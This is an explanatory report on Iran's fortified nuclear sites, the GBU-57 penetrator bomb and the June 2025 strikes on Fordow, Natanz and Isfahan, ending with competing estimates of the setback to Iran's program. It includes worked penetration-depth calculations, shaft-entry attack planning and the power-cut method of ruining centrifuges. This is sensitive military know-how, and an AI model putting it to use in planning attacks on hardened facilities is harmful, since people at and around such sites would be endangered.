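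In April 2021 a second attack hit Natanz, and in June a drone struck a factory at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran moved equipment from Karaj to a workshop at Isfahan. It later repaired the Karaj factory, which resumed making the parts that do not rotate.

Isfahan already had tunnels, which Iran built in about 2005. Iran told the IAEA that they would shelter sensitive materials and equipment in an attack and allow some small-scale uranium conversion. Satellite pictures show that Iran modified them in 2020 and 2021. The timing suggests a response to the sabotage, but Iran has not confirmed this. Outside experts believe the tunnels are even deeper than Fordow, according to a Reuters report in The New Arab, *Did the US destroy Fordow or just delay Iran's nuclear programme?* (2025).

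The replacement near Natanz is inside a mountain about 2 kilometers to the south, called Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La in Persian and Pickaxe Mountain in English. Its tunnels are 6 meters wide and 8 meters high. Experts at the James Martin Center, a nonproliferation institute in California, estimated from the size of the excavated rock heaps and other satellite data that the tunnels are 80 to 100 meters deep, according to an Associated Press report in the Dhaka Courier. The Institute for Science and International Security thought they could go deeper. The rock is volcanic and hard to penetrate, according to Scientific American. When the tunnels first drew attention in 2023, *Iranian Underground Nuclear Facility May Be A Hard Target*, an article on the defense news site TWZ, raised the possibility that even the largest American bomb could not reach them.

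Digging was slow. In September 2025, five years after Salehi's announcement, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso judged in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that construction was in its late stages and had not sped up since the June war. Earlier, one of the two sets of entrances had looked largely complete while water was running out of the other, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex*. Iran therefore had no finished mountain complex to replace the workshop it lost in the Natanz explosion for at least five years, although at least one Western government worried that part of the complex was already in use.

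Work picked up in 2026. In February, The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran was hurrying to protect the complex from airstrikes, as an American or Israeli attack looked likely. In July Trump threatened to bomb it and said there might be centrifuges inside. Outsiders cannot tell whether he was right, because IAEA inspectors have never been there, according to the German broadcaster DW. In September Ynet reported that the site had come through both wars untouched.

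Iran thus dug its new complex at about the same estimated depth as Fordow, perhaps deeper, and in rock hard enough to make an attack more difficult. It was also protecting a new part of its program, because saboteurs had shown that centrifuges were vulnerable on the surface, before they were installed underground.

### The Massive Ordnance Penetrator

The American bomb for such targets is the GBU-57, or Massive Ordnance Penetrator. It weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes) and is 20.5 feet (6.2 meters) long and 31.5 inches (0.8 meters) wide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)*. Only 5,740 pounds (2.6 tonnes) of the weight is explosive, and most of the rest is a thick steel case that has to survive the impact. CSIS put the bomb's power at 11 tons of TNT, which is hard to reconcile with that much explosive.

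A satellite-guided tail steers the bomb. Its fuze can sense when the bomb breaks into an open space, or count the floors it passes through, so that it explodes inside the target. The B-2 stealth bomber is the only aircraft the Air Force has cleared to carry the GBU-57 in combat, and it can carry two.

Scientific American reports that after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American engineers examined bunkers that earlier bombs had hit and found that the bombs had not gone deep enough or done enough damage. This led the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that studies buried targets, to start work on a much larger bomb. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2015), tests began in 2004 and flight tests ran from 2008 to 2010. Boeing got contracts in 2009 to fit the bomb to the aircraft, and the Air Force could use it from 2011.

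In June 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the GBU-57 as a response to Fordow. He said that in 2009 an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency saw secret pictures of construction in an Iranian mountain and spent the next 15 years studying the site, soon with a colleague. They realized that no existing weapon could destroy the plant and helped industry develop the bomb. But TWZ's *Everything We Just Learned About The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator Strikes* pointed out that the agency had been working on the GBU-57 for years by 2009. Caine's account is more convincing as an explanation of the bomb's many later upgrades than of its origin. The Air Force dropped test bombs from B-2s every year from 2014 to 2017 and tried a new fuze on a tunnel in 2020. It ran three more tests in 2021 and 2022 and two at full scale in 2024.

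### Why 60 meters does not mean 60 meters of rock

Newspapers usually report that the GBU-57 can penetrate 200 feet, or about 60 meters. Reuters traced the figure to a 2012 congressional report, which referred to "hardened underground facilities." CISAC gives the same depth for reinforced earth or concrete. Neither description specifies how hard the ground is, which strongly affects the depth.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs components for American nuclear weapons, worked out why by dropping and firing heavy steel bodies into the ground. From 1960 on they recorded how deep each one went and fitted a formula to the results. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, published the later version that the National Research Council used. For a heavy object hitting at more than about 60 meters per second, it is:

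depth = 0.0000175 × S × N × (m ÷ A)^0.7 × (V − 30.5)

The depth is in meters. V is the impact speed in meters per second, m is the bomb's mass in kilograms, and A is its cross-sectional area in square meters. N depends on the shape of the nose and is about 1 for a slender one. S measures how easily the ground gives way, and engineers have to find it by testing. Young gives S as 5 for hard soil and 1 for fairly soft concrete.

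A bomb's weight matters only in relation to its width. Doubling the weight without changing the cross-section adds about 62% to the depth. The GBU-57 weighs 13,600 kilograms and has a cross-section of half a square meter, or about 27,000 kilograms per square meter. The National Research Council's hypothetical bomb weighed only 2,668 kilograms but was slim enough to have almost as much weight per square meter. The table compares the two at 500 meters per second, which the Council considered a reasonable maximum speed for a bomb dropped from high altitude.

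| Ground | S | Council's 2.7-tonne bomb | GBU-57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-strength rock | 0.76 | 7.5 m | 7.9 m |
| Low-strength rock | 1.3 | 12.8 m | 13.5 m |
| Silty clay | 8 | 79 m | about 80 m |

The GBU-57 is five times as heavy as the Council's bomb but goes only about 5% deeper. Its advantage is its explosive, which weighs nearly as much as the Council's entire bomb.

Brumfiel made the same calculation for NPR and also got 7.9 meters in medium-strength rock. The formula gives 60 meters for the GBU-57 only if S is a little under 6, which describes ground slightly softer than Young's hard soil. The published figure is therefore believable for firm earth, but it is too high by a factor of four to eight for rock and about six for fairly soft concrete.

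The formula assumes that the bomb stays in one piece, keeps a steady course and meets uniform ground, but most rock has layers and cracks, which can make a bomb turn as it digs. The National Research Council noted that test bodies had gone up to 50% deeper in rock than predicted, which would put the GBU-57 at about 12 meters in medium-strength rock. The bomb's speed is also uncertain. The only figure the Pentagon has made public is Caine's "greater than 1,000 feet per second," about 305 meters per second, for bombs on their way down Fordow's shafts. At exactly that speed, the formula gives less than 5 meters in medium-strength rock. The Air Force keeps its test results secret, so the bomb may do better than these estimates, but it would have to do far better to come near 60 meters in solid rock.

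A higher impact speed would help only up to a point, because the case and fuze have to survive the deceleration. A bomb that goes from 500 meters per second to zero in 7.9 meters decelerates at an average of about 1,600 times the acceleration of gravity. The Council estimated that the peak is about 50 percent higher than the average.

### Repeated hits and open shafts

If one bomb makes a hole 8 meters deep, the next can start from the bottom of it. The first bomb also breaks up the surrounding rock, which makes it easier to penetrate. Each bomb has to hit the same spot at nearly the same angle, which became practical only with precise guidance.

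Even so, repeated strikes on one spot were unlikely on their own to get through the mountain above Fordow. Six bombs that each added 7.9 meters would dig about 47 meters. If each did 50% better than the formula predicts, they would reach about 71 meters, still short of the 80 to 90 meters over the halls. These estimates are rough because later bombs would hit looser rock but also rubble that had fallen back into the hole.

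A ventilation shaft saves the attacker most of that digging. In the days before the attack, Iran could only try to cover the shafts with concrete. Caine said the planners assigned six bombs to each of two shafts: one to remove the concrete cap, four to go down the shaft and one in reserve. At 1,000 feet per second, a bomb in an open shaft would travel 80 meters in about a quarter of a second.

The shaft also changes how the blast spreads. In solid rock the shock weakens as it expands in every direction, but tunnel walls confine it, so it stays strong for much longer. Caine said that pressure and blast moving through the open tunnels did most of the damage. His account relies on modeling by the military that carried out the attack, and it doesn't establish whether the bombs destroyed the plant.

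### What the bomb depends on

The GBU-57 works best when the attacker knows where the shafts are. The Americans had watched Fordow being built and studied its geology, ventilation and the rock that workers hauled out. Outsiders also had tunnel plans from the Nuclear Archive, and IAEA inspectors had been inside since 2009. Less is publicly known about Pickaxe Mountain. Satellite images have shown digging there for six years, but they cannot show where the tunnels lead. Iran's refusal to let inspectors in may protect the site as much as a few more meters of rock would.

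The United States has only 19 B-2s, which together could carry at most 38 of the bombs, and some are always in maintenance. B-2s are hard for radar to find, but they are slow. CSIS reports that more than 125 American aircraft took part in the June 2025 attack, and that the United States appears to have hit surface-to-air missile sites at Fordow before the bombers arrived. Israel had already been bombing Iran for nine days. A country with intact air defenses would be a much harder target.

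The stock of bombs is small as well. The Air Force's 2015 fact sheet lists 20 under contract. If it had bought no more, the 14 dropped in June 2025 would have been 70% of the total. The real number is secret, as TWZ's *New Fuzes For GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators Requested By USAF* notes, and Boeing has reportedly expanded its capacity to make them. In February 2026 the Air Force was finalizing a contract with Boeing, worth over $100 million, to replace the 14, and it expected the first tail kits in January 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon to Restock Massive Ordinance Penetrator Bombs Dropped by B-2s on Iran*. The article says this will be the last batch.

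Depth is the limit on bombing that more money is least likely to overcome. Jeanloz told NPR that one of the 2005 study's main conclusions is that it is cheaper and easier to dig deeper than to penetrate that far. By the formula, doubling the depth a bomb reaches in a given rock requires making it nearly three times as heavy for its width or roughly doubling its speed. A tunneling crew can keep digging, although Pickaxe Mountain shows that this takes time and can run into water.

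### The next bomb, and the nuclear alternative

The Air Force wants a lighter replacement, the GBU-76 Next Generation Penetrator. Its warhead is supposed to weigh about 22,000 pounds, compared with 27,125 for the GBU-57's, and perform at least as well. By Young's formula, that is possible if the new warhead is slimmer, since at about 28 inches across instead of 31.5 it would have the same weight per square meter of cross-section. The Air Force has also considered adding a rocket motor, which could raise the speed at impact, and it wants the bomb to find its target when satellite navigation is unavailable.

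A smaller bomb would suit the new B-21 bomber, which is smaller than the B-2 and will probably carry no more than one GBU-57. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 B-21s, so it could attack more buried sites at once. But the new bomb has no date for entering service. Applied Research Associates, an engineering company, won a contract in 2025 to build full-scale prototypes, and the Air Force expects to finish demonstrating them at the end of its 2028 fiscal year, according to TWZ's *Next Generation Penetrator Bomb Slated To Replace MOP Has Been Designated GBU-76*.

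Only nuclear weapons can threaten deeper sites from the air. The National Research Council reported that the Pentagon knew of or suspected about 10,000 hardened and deeply buried targets worldwide, some more than 300 meters down in rock. It concluded that conventional bombs could not reach many of the most important ones. One or a few nuclear weapons could threaten many of these, but not all.

A nuclear penetrator's depth follows the same formula as any other penetrator's. It would stop a few meters into rock and rely on its enormous explosion to send a shock the rest of the way. Even at that depth, it would need much less explosive power to destroy a bunker than it would on the surface.

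It does not go nearly deep enough to contain the explosion, however. According to *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), which reported the study's release, the committee took 250 meters as the typical depth of underground facilities and estimated that an attack could kill a million people or more in a heavily populated area. The Council counted about 2,000 targets with a major strategic function, roughly half of them in or near cities. Fordow is 20 to 30 kilometers from Qom, a city of more than a million people.

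The Bush administration had been studying a weapon of this kind, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, with Afghanistan's caves in mind, but the United States eventually abandoned it. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype* that Congress has since authorized $57 million for the 2026 fiscal year for a prototype of a new nuclear weapon against deeply buried targets.

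## The June 2025 strikes, site by site

Israel began the strikes on 13 June 2025, a day after Iran announced that it had built a third enrichment plant. For the first nine days, Israel attacked without American bombers or the GBU-57. Its opening waves used 200 fighter jets and more than 330 bombs and missiles, according to *US Strikes on Iran* (2025), an analysis by PIR Center, a Russian nonproliferation research group.

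Israel's campaign killed the head of Iran's armed forces, the commander of its Revolutionary Guards, two senior air defense officers and several nuclear scientists. Israeli aircraft also attacked air defenses and missile launchers, which let them fly more freely and farther east over time. The attacks on nuclear sites took place during the same campaign. The order of those attacks given below comes mainly from the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) and *Update on Developments in Iran (3)* (2025), and from American and Israeli military statements.

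| Date in June | Attacker | Site | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Israel | Natanz | Pilot plant, power supply, probably the underground halls |
| 13 | Israel | Isfahan | Four buildings, including the conversion plant |
| By 18 | Israel | Karaj and Tehran | Three buildings for making and testing centrifuge parts |
| 19 | Israel | Khondab | Unfinished heavy-water reactor |
| 20–21 | Israel | Isfahan | Six more buildings |
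| 22 | United States | Fordow | Underground plant, with 12 GBU-57s |
| 22 | United States | Natanz | Underground plant, with two GBU-57s |
| 22 | United States | Isfahan | Surface buildings, with cruise missiles |
| 23 | Israel | Fordow | Access routes |

### The power cut at Natanz

On the first day, Israel destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, along with the site's substation, main power building, emergency power supply and backup generators.

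The centrifuges were in danger because they lost backup power along with the main supply. With backup power, operators can slow the machines in a controlled way. The sabotage of April 2021 also cut both supplies at Natanz. David Albright told The Intercept (2021) afterward that the shaking of an uncontrolled slowdown damages the rotors and their bellows, the flexible joints between rotor sections, and breaks some machines apart. The energy that does this damage is already in the spinning rotors, so a thicker roof over the hall would not prevent it. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* adds that the gas inside the halted machines would have solidified.

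Iran thus had four years' warning, but in 2025 an air raid could still reach both power supplies. On 16 June Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the power cut had very likely badly damaged or destroyed all of the roughly 15,000 centrifuges operating in the underground plant, according to the Reuters report *IAEA chief says most machines at Iran's top nuclear site likely destroyed* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

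His estimate covered only operating centrifuges. Albright and Faragasso put the number installed underground at more than 18,400, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* lists 102 installed cascades, of which 83 were operating in May. A blackout does not harm a centrifuge that isn't spinning, so as many as 3,400 may have escaped damage from the power loss.

The underground halls may also have been bombed. On 16 June, Grossi told the IAEA's board that nothing indicated a physical attack on them. A day later, the agency said satellite images showed signs of direct hits on the halls. Albright and Faragasso counted two or three small craters above them. They think Israel used a narrow penetrating weapon with a shaped charge, which directs most of its explosive force forward and leaves little trace on the surface. Israeli officials were unsure how well it had worked.

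Natanz is weaker evidence than it first seemed that cutting the power can ruin a buried plant, because both attacks happened on the same day and no outside inspector has been in the halls to find out which of them broke the machines.

As far as outsiders could tell, Israel did not try the method at Fordow in the first week either. On 19 June the IAEA still had not seen any damage there. It is unclear whether Fordow's transformers were still in their separate building, as they were in 2009, or why Israel did not attack them.

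### Trucks, earth and concrete

Iran told the IAEA on 13 June that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, according to the AFP report *IAEA chief demands access to Iran’s nuclear sites* (2025).

Satellites photographed some of the preparations. On 19 June, 16 trucks stood along the road to Fordow's tunnel entrance. By the next day most had moved about a kilometer away, but other trucks and several bulldozers were near the entrance. The satellite company Maxar published the pictures as news of the American attack broke, and many people concluded that Iran had been removing its uranium.

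TWZ's *Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (2025) gives a better explanation for the trucks, which is that they were probably helping to seal the entrances. Most were dump trucks, which are poorly suited to moving delicate equipment, and pictures taken after the attack showed earth packed into the entrances. Iran was doing similar work at Isfahan on 20 June.

Iran had reason to fear a ground raid on Fordow. On 18 June Axios reported that Israeli officials had told the Trump administration they might not be able to bomb deep enough into the mountain but could perhaps "do it with humans." Israeli commandos had destroyed a missile factory in Syria the year before. Israel's growing control of the air made a raid more plausible, though still very dangerous.

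None of this rules out that Iran removed uranium before the tunnels closed. Albright and Faragasso thought Iran might have tried, but they also considered that it might have trusted the mountain to protect valuable items and been moving them *into* Fordow. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center noted that Iran could plainly still move trucks in daylight. Trump said that nothing had left. According to *Pentagon details US strike on Iran nuclear sites* (Watkins, 2025), he said the vehicles belonged to workers who were covering the shafts with concrete.

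General Caine said the Americans used two of their 14 GBU-57s on the concrete slabs that Iran had put over the ventilation shafts, one for each slab. CSIS suggested that Iran could also have filled the centrifuge hall with an inert gas. Uranium hexafluoride forms poisonous compounds when it reacts with moisture in the air, so keeping damp air out would have made the hall easier to reenter after an attack.

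Sealing the tunnels may even have made bombing more likely because, as TWZ points out, it left heavy bombs as the main way to attack the plant without nuclear weapons. That suspicion is reasonable, but TWZ offers no evidence that the sealing influenced Trump's decision.

### Twenty-five minutes on 22 June

Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025) is a transcript of the briefing that Caine gave a few hours after the American attack. Seven B-2 bombers took off from the United States around midnight on the night of 20 June and flew east. Others flew west over the Pacific as a decoy, which very few planners and senior officials knew about. The seven bombers flew for 18 hours to reach their targets, refueling several times and using their radios as little as possible.

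At about 5 p.m. Washington time on 21 June, an American submarine launched more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. As the bombers entered Iran, the force used decoys, and fighters flew ahead to look for enemy aircraft and missile batteries. Near Fordow and Natanz, the escorts fired at possible air defense sites without waiting for them to shoot.

The first B-2 dropped two GBU-57s on Fordow at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time, which was 2:10 a.m. on 22 June in Iran. The other bombers followed, and the attack was over by 7:05 p.m. The Tomahawks were launched before the first bombs fell but timed to hit Isfahan last, so that explosions there would not warn Iran while the bombers were still approaching Fordow. Caine knew of no shots fired at the American aircraft on the way in or out. Iran's fighters never took off, and he said its missile systems did not appear to have detected the force.

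The Americans used about 75 guided weapons, including the GBU-57s and the Tomahawks. A US official told the Associated Press that twelve of the GBU-57s fell on Fordow and two on Natanz (Copp and Baldor, 2025, *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*). A B-2 carries two of these bombs, so six bombers dropped their full loads on Fordow and the seventh dropped its load on Natanz.

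### Six holes above Fordow

Caine explained the attack on Fordow more fully four days later, in a briefing that Iran Watch published as *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025). He showed an old picture of the mountain with a main exhaust shaft and a ventilation shaft on either side of it. The planners had chosen two ventilation shafts for the bombs to enter through. They gave each of the 12 bombs its own angle, heading and fuze setting so that bombs entering the same shaft would damage different parts of the plant.

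Satellite pictures taken after the attack show six holes, in two groups of three. Pete Hegseth, then the defense secretary, told reporters that the holes were the vents and their caps, and that it was wrong to think of them as the points where bombs had struck. He said that at each location one bomb took off the cap and the other five went down the center hole.

Outside analysts disagree. Albright and Faragasso say bombs made all six holes, and Wells, Morrison and colleagues (2025) also call them impact points in *Iran Update, June 29, 2025*, a report from the Institute for the Study of War. On this view, 12 bombs made six holes because some entered holes that earlier bombs had made.

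In both accounts, the bombs hit weak points that the attackers had chosen in advance, but the accounts differ on how much rock was in the way. Bombs falling down an open shaft would meet almost none. If they instead struck in pairs and dug six separate holes in medium-strength rock, Young's formula gives a depth of about 16 meters for each pair. Even 50% more depth would take them to only about 24 meters, far short of the halls.

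Hegseth's explanation also has a problem, because Caine described one set of three openings, while the satellite pictures show two sets of three holes on opposite sides of the ridge. Albright and Faragasso laid the plans from Iran's Nuclear Archive over the pictures to work out what was underneath. One set lies over a ventilation structure that leads to a central corridor between the two main halls. The other is above the southern end of the centrifuge hall, where Iran had buried a service structure in 2009. If explosions reached the plant at both places, one blast would have run along the corridor and the other down the length of the centrifuge hall, at right angles to the corridor.

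This plausibly explains why the Americans chose those points, but it doesn't prove that the bombs got through. Caine said that the weapons had been released correctly, hit their aim points and exploded. Pilots in the later aircraft saw the first bombs go off, and one compared the flash to daylight. Caine left the official damage assessment to the intelligence agencies because, he said, "we don't grade our own homework." On the day of the attack, Grossi told the UN Security Council that nobody, including the IAEA, could assess the damage underground.

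### Two bombs for Natanz, none for Isfahan's tunnels

Natanz needed far fewer bombs. Its halls are a little more than 50 feet (15 meters) underground, according to Zero Day, and a GBU-57 can penetrate much deeper than that in ordinary soil. Israel had also already struck the site. Albright and Faragasso saw one large new hole above the halls and thought the second bomb might have followed the first into it. The PIR Center, citing CNN's analysis of satellite images, reports two craters, about 5.5 and 3.2 meters wide.

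The United States dropped no penetrating bombs at Isfahan. Israel had already attacked the surface buildings twice, using nearly 50 aircraft and about 150 bombs and missiles in the first raid. American cruise missiles then hit more of these buildings. Ordinary weapons were enough for the buildings, but not for the tunnels.

In public, Caine said only that the Tomahawks had been aimed at "surface infrastructure." In a classified briefing on 26 June, he told senators that Isfahan's tunnels were so deep that the GBU-57 would probably not have been effective, according to Bertrand and Cohen's CNN report, *US did not use bunker-buster bombs on one of Iran’s nuclear sites*. The report relies on three people who heard him and a fourth who was told what he said. American officials believed that nearly 60% of Iran's enriched uranium was in those tunnels.

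Some Republican members of Congress gave a different reason after their briefings, saying that destroying the uranium had never been part of the mission. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, said that some of what Iran had was too deep for American bombs ever to reach. Both statements may be true, but the United States could come back for the tunnels if it had simply chosen other targets, whereas a second strike would achieve little if it had no bomb that could reach them.

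Depth alone does not explain why the Americans dropped no GBU-57s on Isfahan, because Fordow is also deeper than the bomb can penetrate through solid rock. The Americans attacked Fordow through its shafts, and nothing in the reported briefings suggests that they knew of a similar way into Isfahan's tunnels. Before CNN published Caine's explanation, CSIS had suggested that Isfahan might simply have stronger air defenses. The seven bombers also had no GBU-57s left over, and attacking Isfahan as heavily as Fordow would have taken another six B-2s.

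The tunnel entrances were damaged, and Albright and Faragasso thought that all four had collapsed. But Iran had filled them with earth two days earlier, and Lewis doubted that the missiles made much difference or even hit the entrances.

### What the attack required

The United States could attack Fordow this way because it had studied the plant for years. An attacker who started looking after 2009 would have missed the buried service structure. The planners also had to keep watching until the last days, when they worked out the dimensions of Iran's new concrete slabs. Much of that knowledge applied only to Fordow. Caine said other officers were studying other buried sites in the same way, but he didn't name them.

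The bombers also needed safe passage. Caine acknowledged that the Americans took advantage of Israel's earlier work when they chose their route. The force included dozens of tankers and the fighters that flew ahead. It is hard to tell how much each part contributed, because Iran never fired. Its defenses may have been too badly damaged to respond, or may not have detected the B-2s in time.

Even so, there was little room for losses. Each shaft had one reserve bomb, but a missing B-2 would have meant two fewer bombs, and no other type of aircraft could have replaced it.

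The attack was also limited in scope. Earlier in 2025, the US military had estimated that definitively neutralizing Iran's nuclear sites could take at least 30 days of strikes, according to a Politico report cited by TWZ. The 22 June raid took 25 minutes and used no penetrating weapons on Isfahan's tunnels or Pickaxe Mountain, so its success as a flying operation is little evidence of whether the United States could have carried out the longer campaign.

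Finally, Iran could not hit back in the same way. On 23 June it fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. That morning, the Americans had seen signs of a coming attack and moved most people off the base, leaving about 44 soldiers to operate two Patriot air defense batteries. Those soldiers and Qatari crews fired at the incoming missiles, and the base suffered limited damage. The ceasefire followed on 24 June, after Iran fired a last salvo of 14 missiles at Israel.

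Iran could hit Israeli cities and American bases in the region, but it could not bomb nuclear plants in the United States, so Trump could order the attack without risking similar facilities at home. The decision would have been much harder against a country that could destroy American reactors, chip factories or data centers in return.

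## What the strikes destroyed and what survived

Within about ten days of the American attack, and with no inspectors in the halls at Natanz or Fordow, estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to many years. The estimates differed partly because people disagreed about the facts and partly because they were measuring different things.

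### Judging a buried hall from outside

Analysts usually start with the craters in satellite pictures. They lay a building plan over a picture to tell whether a bomb came down above a hall or beside it. They cannot see how deep it went, because a penetrating bomb leaves much the same hole whether it wrecks the hall or stops in the rock. The Institute's first report on Natanz, on 13 June, highlighted the damage to the pilot plant and the electrical equipment. Pictures from the next day showed small craters above the underground halls, and Albright and Faragasso raised their estimate of the damage below. They still thought the Israeli bombs had succeeded only if the centrifuges had suffered more damage than the power cut alone would have caused, and no picture could show whether they had.

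Analysts can easily see collapsed tunnel entrances but can learn little from them about the hall inside, only that those entrances are unusable for now. At Fordow and Isfahan, Iran had also filled the entrances itself, so earth blocking one could be damage from the strikes or protection Iran added.

Military engineers can model the damage inside a buried hall without seeing it. They calculate the pressure in each part of the hall from the bomb's weight, speed and fuze setting, the type of rock and the shape of the tunnels. Centrifuges are delicate, so a blast too weak to bring down the roof could still ruin them. But the result depends on the assumptions, above all that the bombs went down the shafts. General Caine's account of the blast inside Fordow came from this kind of modeling.

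Intelligence agencies can also intercept phone calls and messages. An Iranian engineer who has been inside the hall may tell a superior more about the damage than satellite images could show. He may also be guessing, hiding a failure or trying to mislead anyone listening in. Agencies rarely release intercepts, so outsiders cannot judge them.

Inspectors can remove much of this guesswork. Before the strikes, IAEA staff counted centrifuges and checked how much uranium Iran had and how far it was enriched. Of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, the agency had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg, according to its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Going back in would be dangerous as well as politically difficult. The agency thought toxic uranium compounds might have spread inside the halls at Natanz.

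### The estimates of June and July 2025

*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects most of the early official estimates. The view of CIA director John Ratcliffe comes secondhand from CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*.

| Date in 2025 | Who | Known basis | Setback | What the estimate measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late June | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Classified report, described to CNN | "Maybe a few months" | The nuclear program |
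| Late June | Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | Official statement | "Years" | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| Late June | Albright and Faragasso | Satellite pictures, building plans, IAEA and Israeli reports | "A long time" | Iran's earlier enrichment capability |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Official statement | "Many years" | Ability to build nuclear weapons |
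| Late June | John Ratcliffe, CIA | Reported view | Reportedly agreed with Israel | Ability to build nuclear weapons |
| 29 June | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Interview, citing Iran's industrial skills | "Matter of months" | Resuming some enrichment |
| 2 July | Pentagon | Official statement | One to two years | The nuclear program |

Gabbard's and Grossi's seemingly contradictory accounts could both be right. Rebuilding three large sites could take years, while connecting a few surviving or spare cascades might take months. Grossi also called the sites "severely damaged" in the same interview.

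The Israeli commission's estimate covered more than enrichment. Israel had killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. According to Albright and Faragasso, Israeli bombs had also destroyed several sites linked to past and more recent weapons work. A country can regain some enrichment quickly and still need much longer to make a working bomb.

The DIA's estimate reflects a disagreement about the facts. Officials who described the report to CNN said that the centrifuges were largely intact and that the strikes had not destroyed the enriched uranium. Later evidence mostly contradicts the claim about centrifuges. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported that the Institute had used new IAEA reports to conclude in September 2025 that the attacks had "destroyed or made inoperative" all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed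 at the three enrichment sites. "Inoperative" could include undamaged machines that have no power. The DIA's view of the uranium has held up better. Vice President JD Vance admitted on 23 June that Washington didn't know whether the strikes had destroyed the stockpile, and said the aim had been to bury it.

Everyone who made these estimates knew they would affect the argument over the war. Trump insisted the strikes had "obliterated" the program, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said they had achieved nothing significant. Israel wanted to show that its campaign had worked. CSIS argues that Israel's view still deserves weight because Israeli spies have thoroughly penetrated Iran's military and political institutions. That is a fair reason to think Israel had good information, though outsiders cannot check how Israel used it.

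### A setback is not the time to a bomb

Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* that, before the June 2025 war, US intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran would need nine months to build a nuclear weapon. After the war, the agencies raised their estimate to one year.

On those figures, the strikes added three months, which is close to the DIA's leaked estimate. The Pentagon's one to two years was also an estimate of the delay, so it is not comparable to the agencies' new one-year figure, which is how long Iran would need to build a bomb from that point. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and Jeffrey Lewis also thought Iran could build a weapon within a year by restarting surviving centrifuges, building new ones, opening an undeclared plant and using its existing enriched uranium. CSIS responds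 that a great deal would have to go right for Iran, though it does not rule the scenario out.

Holdren's example of losing 99% of the centrifuges helps explain how the strikes could add so little time. The remaining 1% would have a capacity of 600 to 1,000 SWU a year. The table shows how long those machines would need to make 25 kg of 93% enriched uranium, roughly enough for one simple bomb.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work | Time with 1% of earlier capacity |
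|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39 kg | 133 SWU | 1.6 to 2.7 months |
| 5% | 493 kg | 1,450 SWU | 17 to 29 months |
| Natural uranium | 5,800 kg | 5,050 SWU | 5 to 8.4 years |

With all its centrifuges, Iran could have done the work in the top row in less than a day. Losing 99% of them would make that step take a hundred times as long, but would still add less than three months. Without the 60% stockpile, the remaining 1% would have to start from uranium enriched to 5% and would need about eleven times as long. Damage to the centrifuges therefore matters fairly little if Iran can still get to the stockpile, but a great deal if it can't.

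Iran would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that this made the location of the stockpile irrelevant. The strikes had destroyed the conversion plant at Isfahan, and he said Iran could not make a weapon without one. Albright and Faragasso agreed that conversion was a bottleneck, but made a much weaker claim. Iran had tested the lost metal line with 20% uranium and would have to build a new one in secret, which they called risky and "potentially time-consuming." Rubio's argument holds only until Iran builds a replacement, and without inspectors nobody outside Iran can tell when that happens.

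### Where the 60% stockpile is

The 440.9 kg of 60% material was a small part of the 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium that the IAEA estimated Iran had on 13 June 2025. The total also included 6,024.4 kg of gas enriched to up to 5% and 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20%. The 5% material could in principle yield enough weapons-grade uranium for about a dozen bombs, but by Holdren's figures Iran would need 18 to 30 years to produce that much with 1% of its earlier capacity, so the search has focused on the 60% material.

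Most of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably at Isfahan. The IAEA's February 2026 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, confirmed that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the tunnels there. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* noted that the agency had not confirmed this before, and that the agency and Western governments believed most of the 60% stockpile was intact.

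Estimates of the amount at each site differ. In March 2026 the agency thought that a little over 200 kg remained at Isfahan and some at Natanz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). The Institute estimated 265 to 287 kg at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. If the Institute is right, at least 74 kg, nearly enough for two bombs, was somewhere else.

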